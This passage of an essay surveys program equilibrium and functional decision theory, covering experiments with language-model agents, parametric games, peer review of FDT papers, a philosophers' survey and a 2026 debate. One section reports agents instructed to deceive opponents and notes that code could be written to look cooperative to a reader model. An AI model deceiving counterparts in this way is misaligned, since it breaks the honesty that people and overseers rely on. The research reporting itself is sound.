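With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, such accuracy would be enough to reward cooperation. Suppose a reader cooperates with programs it judges cooperative and is right with probability *p* about both kinds. Cooperating with such a reader is better if *p* is above 75%, the same threshold as for an EDT agent whose opponent may match her choice. But the strategies in the library were not written to mislead a reader. An opponent with something to gain would write code that looks cooperative, and o4-mini's accuracy on that kind of code could be much lower. (Newer models might do better at reading it, and also at writing it.)

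In the second part, the model Kimi K2 played both sides. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a Python program to play a ten-round game, after seeing its opponent's program from the previous stage. The programs could also read each other while they ran. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour.

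The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't do much better than them. All three types earned most when paired with a cooperative agent, and cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate how the types would spread. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either all cooperative or all deceptive agents was stable.

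This is weaker evidence about program equilibrium than it may seem. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. Because each game had ten rounds, a program could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading its opponent's code. A one-round game, like the one in the 2013 tournament, would have tested the value of visible code more directly.

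Another limit is that all the agents ran on one model, whose training data probably included strategies like tit for tat. The comparison between types covers only three sets of instructions, so it can't rule out that another program would have done better against them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also note that they assumed perfect transparency and did not use formal verification.

### Programs with adjustable numbers

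The programs considered so far are texts, but a trained neural network is a long list of numbers. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a version in which each player chooses a single number θ, and the probability that she cooperates is:

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂)

Here θ₁ is her own number, θ₂ is the other player's, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number, with zero meaning no response. Each player then learns by repeatedly moving their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

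Near the midpoint, where both cooperate half the time, learning leads towards cooperation if γ is above a threshold. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. The threshold is:

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used throughout, this is 2/4, or 0.5. When a player raises her number slightly, she becomes more likely to cooperate, which lowers her expected payoff by 1 per unit of probability. The other player's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much, which raises the first player's expected payoff by 2 per unit. She therefore gains overall if 2γ is greater than 1. An EDT or FDT agent makes the same comparison when she asks whether her cooperation makes the other player's at least 50 percentage points more likely. Here, though, the connection is ordinary causation,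 because the other player reads the first player's number and responds to it.

Todorov and colleagues tested the formula with 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5, using 20 random starting points for each. With their payoffs, the predicted threshold is 3/7 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1/7 for Chicken, and learning switched from defection to cooperation close to these values. For Chicken, they started the runs ten times closer to the midpoint than for the other games, so the result doesn't cover a driver who already strongly favors going straight.

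Players can also learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3, full cooperation is an equilibrium at γ = 1.5. But at γ = 0.7, which is above the threshold, a player could gain about 1 by moving her number away from full cooperation while the other player's stayed fixed.

The main limitation is that the experimenters set γ, and it is the same for both players. A player can choose her number, but she can't choose to stop responding to the other player's, which is what a driver does when she throws out her steering wheel. In a further experiment, the players were small neural networks that could learn how strongly to respond as well as what number to choose. They reached high payoffs when they started with a coupling of 1.5, but did not reliably learn to cooperate when they started with none.

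## Whether any replacement has been developed and reviewed

Program games have theorems that readers can check and programs they can run. In November 2010, writers on LessWrong argued over whether the theories meant to replace CDT had anything comparable. One side claimed that an AI could use decision theories that do strictly better than CDT and are not exploitable, and that two such AIs would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they could communicate first. A sceptic replied that even supporters of these theories didn't claim to do better on every problem. He pointed out that game theorists already knew ordinary ways to get agents to cooperate, such as exchanging hostages, and wondered why the forum cited so little of their work. He said he would be surprised to see any of these ideas in the peer-reviewed literature, but eager to read more if that happened.

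Others answered that situations where CDT loses are easy to find. The sceptic asked which theory they would replace it with, and whether they could prove that nobody would find situations where the new theory loses. One participant said there would be no such situations if outcomes depended only on the agent's decisions and the agent always knew the full problem, but didn't give a proof.

The sceptic also thought the comparison was unfair, because it let the new agents announce their commitments through a channel that CDT agents didn't have. An opponent largely agreed, and asked what a CDT agent would commit to if it had the channel too. The sceptic answered that it would pretend to be one of the new agents whenever lying would benefit it. He added that a theory for advising a programmer is no better than a theory for advising the agent, because the programmer chooses earlier, with different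 goals and knowledge.

### The record since then

The table compares the main candidates. Most published criticism concerns the older theories. The main reply to functional decision theory (FDT) in an academic publication is Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024).

| Candidate | Formula | Can a computer run it? | Results | Venue | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
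| Evidential decision theory | Yes | Yes, given the agent's probabilities | A representation theorem | Books by Jeffrey (1965) and Ahmed (2014) | Lewis; Levinstein and Soares |
| Resolute and cohesive choice | Yes, in Meacham's version | Yes, given the agent's initial credences | Mainly verdicts on cases | McClennen's book (1990); *Philosophical Studies* (2010) | Greene, on Meacham's version |
| Updateless decision theory | Yes, with one term undefined | Only if someone supplies that term | Verdicts on cases | Forum posts from 2009 on | Mainly its own developers |
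| Functional decision theory | Yes | Only on a graph that someone supplies | Verdicts on cases | *The Journal of Philosophy* (2020) | Kocurek in a proceedings; Schwarz and MacAskill online |
| Program equilibrium | Yes | Yes, though proof searches may be too slow | A folk theorem and theorems about particular programs | *Games and Economic Behavior* (2004); *Journal of Symbolic Logic* (2019) | Oesterheld, on fragility |

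Reviewed work had given some support to the claim about two cooperating AIs before anyone made it on the forum. J. V. Howard's paper on programs that recognise their own copies appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 1988, and Tennenholtz's folk theorem followed in 2004. Barasz and colleagues circulated their proof-based programs as a preprint and in a shorter workshop paper, and Critch's theorem about limited proof searches then passed review at a logic journal. But none of these papers offers a replacement for CDT, because a program's owner can still use CDT to decide which program to run.

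Even the formal statements of FDT differ. Topper treats the agent's decision function as the only cause of her act. Levinstein and Soares can't do this in their case about shooting a tyrant, because some people in it are wired to shoot regardless of what they conclude. In Kocurek's version, the algorithm scores each option and the agent takes the highest-scoring one, while in Yudkowsky and Soares's version the algorithm returns an act. These differences don't affect the answer in Newcomb's problem, but a programmer would have to choose between the versions.

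### The long paper and its referee

Yudkowsky and Soares's long paper has circulated as a preprint since 2017. Schwarz refereed it for a journal he doesn't name. The paper had already been through one round of revision when he recommended major changes, and the editors rejected it.

Schwarz thinks a paper deserves publication if it makes a significant point, is clearly written, places itself correctly in the literature and supports its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought the long paper met only the first standard. He also doesn't believe the theory, but says this didn't affect his recommendation, since arguments in published papers rarely convince him.

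One of Schwarz's complaints was that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between two suppositions. In much of the paper they seem to ask what would happen if the agent performed an act, and elsewhere they ask what would happen if FDT recommended it. The two differ in Blackmail, where the letter would probably never arrive if FDT recommended refusing, so the agent would have nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised them to keep only the second supposition.

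The switch matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem for CDT, a counterpart of Jeffrey's for EDT, also applies to FDT. Joyce's theorem requires that when an agent supposes that she performs an act, she becomes certain of it and her probabilities stay coherent. Schwarz doubts that FDT meets either requirement. If he is right, FDT lacks the kind of general support that EDT has had since Jeffrey.

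Schwarz also found that the paper omitted the theories closest to its own, Gauthier's constrained maximisation and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, which both grew out of cases like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin. He called Yudkowsky and Soares's criticisms of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken", partly because they discussed Pearl's version of CDT and ignored most of the others.

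This account comes from one referee, who opposes the theory. He still thinks the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision, and he denies that the editors rejected it because its authors were outsiders. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so a rejection is weak evidence against a theory.

### The paper that appeared

The shorter paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", was published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020, nine and a half years after the sceptic said he would be surprised. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had announced in November 2019 that the journal had accepted a revised version. Levinstein and Soares wrote in the manuscript's abstract that EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples". The published abstract drops the word "fatal", which suggests some caution.

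A philosophy journal accepts a paper when its editors and referees find the argument worth printing, whether or not they believe the conclusion. Journals and academic presses have published defences of both one-boxing and two-boxing for half a century, and at most one side is right. In the paper that referees accepted, Levinstein and Soares themselves say that FDT needs a better-developed theory of what would follow if a function returned a different output.

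Inferring what the authors believe is also risky. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, originally counted Levinstein as the only academic decision theorist who adopts FDT. A correction to the essay says that Levinstein doesn't adopt it and puts the number at zero.

Peer review can establish more when a paper contains a theorem, as with Tennenholtz's result, because referees can check the proof. They have no such procedure for deciding whether the hitchhiker should pay her driver, since that disagreement is over what makes an act rational.

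### A causal theorist's reply

Kocurek's eight-page paper appears in the *Proceedings of the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium*. Kocurek supports CDT, but the paper asks only whether FDT's counterfactuals are hopeless, not whether FDT gives the right answers. Let *s* be a state of the world and V(*a*, *s*) the utility of performing *a* in that state. The double bar means that the agent revises her probabilities by supposing, rather than learning, what follows it. Each sum is over all the states.

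CDT: Σ P(*s* ‖ *a*) · V(*a*, *s*)

FDT: Σ P(*s* ‖ the algorithm scores *a* highest) · V(*a*, *s*)

The second supposition is impossible if "the algorithm" names a particular function that in fact scores another act highest. Kocurek points out that the phrase can also mean whichever algorithm the agent happens to use. The number of planets could have been nine, although the number eight couldn't have been nine. Similarly, the agent could have used an algorithm that favoured *a*, even if the one she uses couldn't have favoured it. On this reading she supposes something possible, as Schwarz had suggested.

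Most people don't know which algorithm they use, so the possible supposition suits them. Kocurek checks that it gives FDT's usual answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. But none of these includes a twin whose programmer arrived at the same algorithm independently, a case that Schwarz's version may not cover either.

If a program knows its own source code and stays certain of it while supposing a different output, it still has to suppose something impossible. Kocurek thinks it can do this. Philosophers have several accounts of such reasoning, including one in which the thinker changes the meanings of her words until the supposition is true. Schwarz had worried that the revised probabilities would break the rules of probability. Kocurek answers that they can still obey them if the theorist states the rules using his own "not" and "and", whose meanings stay fixed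 while the agent's change.

That leaves open which reinterpretations the agent should consider, and Kocurek says the theory is not complete. One suggestion is to let artificial agents learn which causal graphs, or other models, produce the best results over a range of typical scenarios. An agent trained this way would learn whatever works against the opponents it meets. FDT requires a graph that separates shared algorithms from other correlations, and this training would not guarantee one.

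### Who had the ideas first

Nobody submitted updateless decision theory to this kind of scrutiny. Dai stated it in a 2009 forum post and has since said he dislikes writing academic papers. He has also said that nobody, himself included, has found a rigorous version without serious open problems. He now regards the theory as a promising direction, not as a good decision theory. He isn't sure that a person should pay in counterfactual mugging, though he is more confident that people should build AIs that pay. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the theory should be evidential or causal, and Dai now says he is confused about that question.

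The philosopher Hilary Greaves said in a podcast interview that it was unclear whether timeless, updateless and functional decision theory amounted to a real competitor, because nobody had written them up as precisely as CDT and EDT.

Dai nevertheless found it curious that academic philosophers hadn't adopted or rediscovered his ideas, and he suggested that the profession had blind spots. Other forum members replied that philosophers had published many of these ideas first. McClennen's book on resolute choice appeared in 1990, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on dynamic choice has a section on the subject. Meacham's cohesive theory came out in 2010, the year after Dai's post, but the journal had received the article in 2008. One critic thought that Meacham's theory, scored with Spohn's kind of causal graph, was basically the same as updateless or functional decision theory.

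Dai answered that these were separate parts. As far as he knew, no philosopher had combined choosing a policy in advance with treating the agent as an algorithm until Levinstein and Soares did. Their paper cites both Meacham and Spohn, and he assumed the reviewers hadn't asked them to use an existing theory's name. He conceded that he had seen Meacham's and Spohn's papers before and forgotten them.

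Judging by the dates, philosophers were the first to write about choosing a policy in advance, and they had also written about copies. A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed to a 1991 article in *Mind* in which John Leslie argued that if someone with a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone, they ensure that the clone kills one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem.

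Dai's claim holds up better for the combination. Even so, the evidential form of Meacham's theory is close to updateless EDT, which gives the same answers as FDT in all three cases that MacDermott and colleagues compared. FDT adds the graph of logical dependence, which is the part with the best claim to be new, but nobody yet knows how to construct that graph from evidence.

### How philosophers divide

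David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem in their 2020 PhilPapers survey. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,071 of the 1,785 respondents gave an answer, and the other 714 skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives the figures for specialists.

| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
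|---|---|---|---|
| All who answered | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 41% | 29% |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 29% | 21% |

The remaining 31% of all respondents gave some other answer. The last two rows come from a narrower set of departments, which the survey used for comparison with 2009. The specialties in those rows are the only ones in the post's list in which more people chose one box than two, and the groups are so small that two or three people could have reversed the result.

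The post's author thinks decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong", since one-boxers end up richer. A causal theorist could say the specialists have studied the arguments more closely. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because people who find two-boxing convincing may also be more likely to take up decision theory. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim their figures are a guide to the truth.

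About a fifth of the specialists surveyed reject the causal answer to the standard problem, but the survey doesn't show how many philosophers accept FDT. Someone who takes one box may follow EDT, agree with Spohn or Gauthier, or have no theory at all. The version with two transparent boxes would have been more informative, because EDT and FDT recommend different choices in it.

### The 2026 exchange

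Bentham's Bulldog relies partly on expert opinion, arguing that people should be sceptical of a theory that nearly every relevant expert rejects after considering it at length. The other two arguments are that functional decision theory is too vague to recommend anything and that the recommendations people attribute to it are absurd.

The charge of vagueness applies even to Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent's algorithm returns "one box", and the predictor uses a different program that usually agrees with it. According to the essay, no fact determines what the predictor's program would have returned if the agent's had returned "both boxes".

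A supporter might try to settle this with ordinary probabilities, and the essay considers what happens then:

1. Suppose the agent asks how rich she would expect to be on learning that her algorithm returns "one box". If the predictor only checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers, a one-boxing algorithm is evidence that she lacks it. She then takes one box, although FDT is supposed to tell her to take both.
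2. Suppose she counts only what her output reveals about other algorithms, since a gene isn't an algorithm. Then imagine an algorithm that checks people for a lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Her decision to abstain is evidence about that algorithm's output, so she abstains, which is again the wrong answer for FDT.

The essay concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that captures more than how often their outputs match, and that there is currently no prospect of one.

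When the essay appeared on LessWrong, one commenter replied with a case that uses no correlations. An agent is in a red room and its twin is in a blue room. Their programs are written in two languages that are identical except that capital and lowercase letters are swapped. The agent supposes that its algorithm cooperates. If it swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, it gets a valid record of the algorithm cooperating in the blue room. It can also prove that translating the code never changes what a program does, so it can deduce that the twin cooperates too.

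The commenter's proof answers the essay for programs that are provably equivalent, but the essay already makes an exception, in a footnote, for algorithms whose outputs always match. The two sides are therefore closer on exact copies than the essay's title suggests, and they mostly disagree about agents that are only partly alike. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing your own algorithm would change your brother's, or whether changing Claude Opus 4.6's would change Claude Opus 4.7's. The proof doesn't cover those cases, because nobody can turn one brother's reasoning into the other's by swapping a few words.

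Another reader, who supports LessWrong's theories, thought the essay should at least have acknowledged that FDT contains important ideas. The reader also recommended Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation. On that account, the two calculators in MacAskill's example, which differ only in their use of the minus sign, run the same algorithm with different labels.

The sceptic's distinction between programmer and agent came up again. Bentham's Bulldog holds that a decision theory concerns what it is wise for an agent to do at the moment of choice, and that how to program an AI is a separate question. A commenter complained that this wins the argument by definition. Schmied thinks the debate is stuck because the two sides have different aims.

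The same commenter challenged the appeal to experts, writing that many accomplished philosophers now do some of their work at AI companies and independent research organisations, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. The commenter gives no names or numbers, and Bentham's Bulldog cites no survey for the figure of zero.
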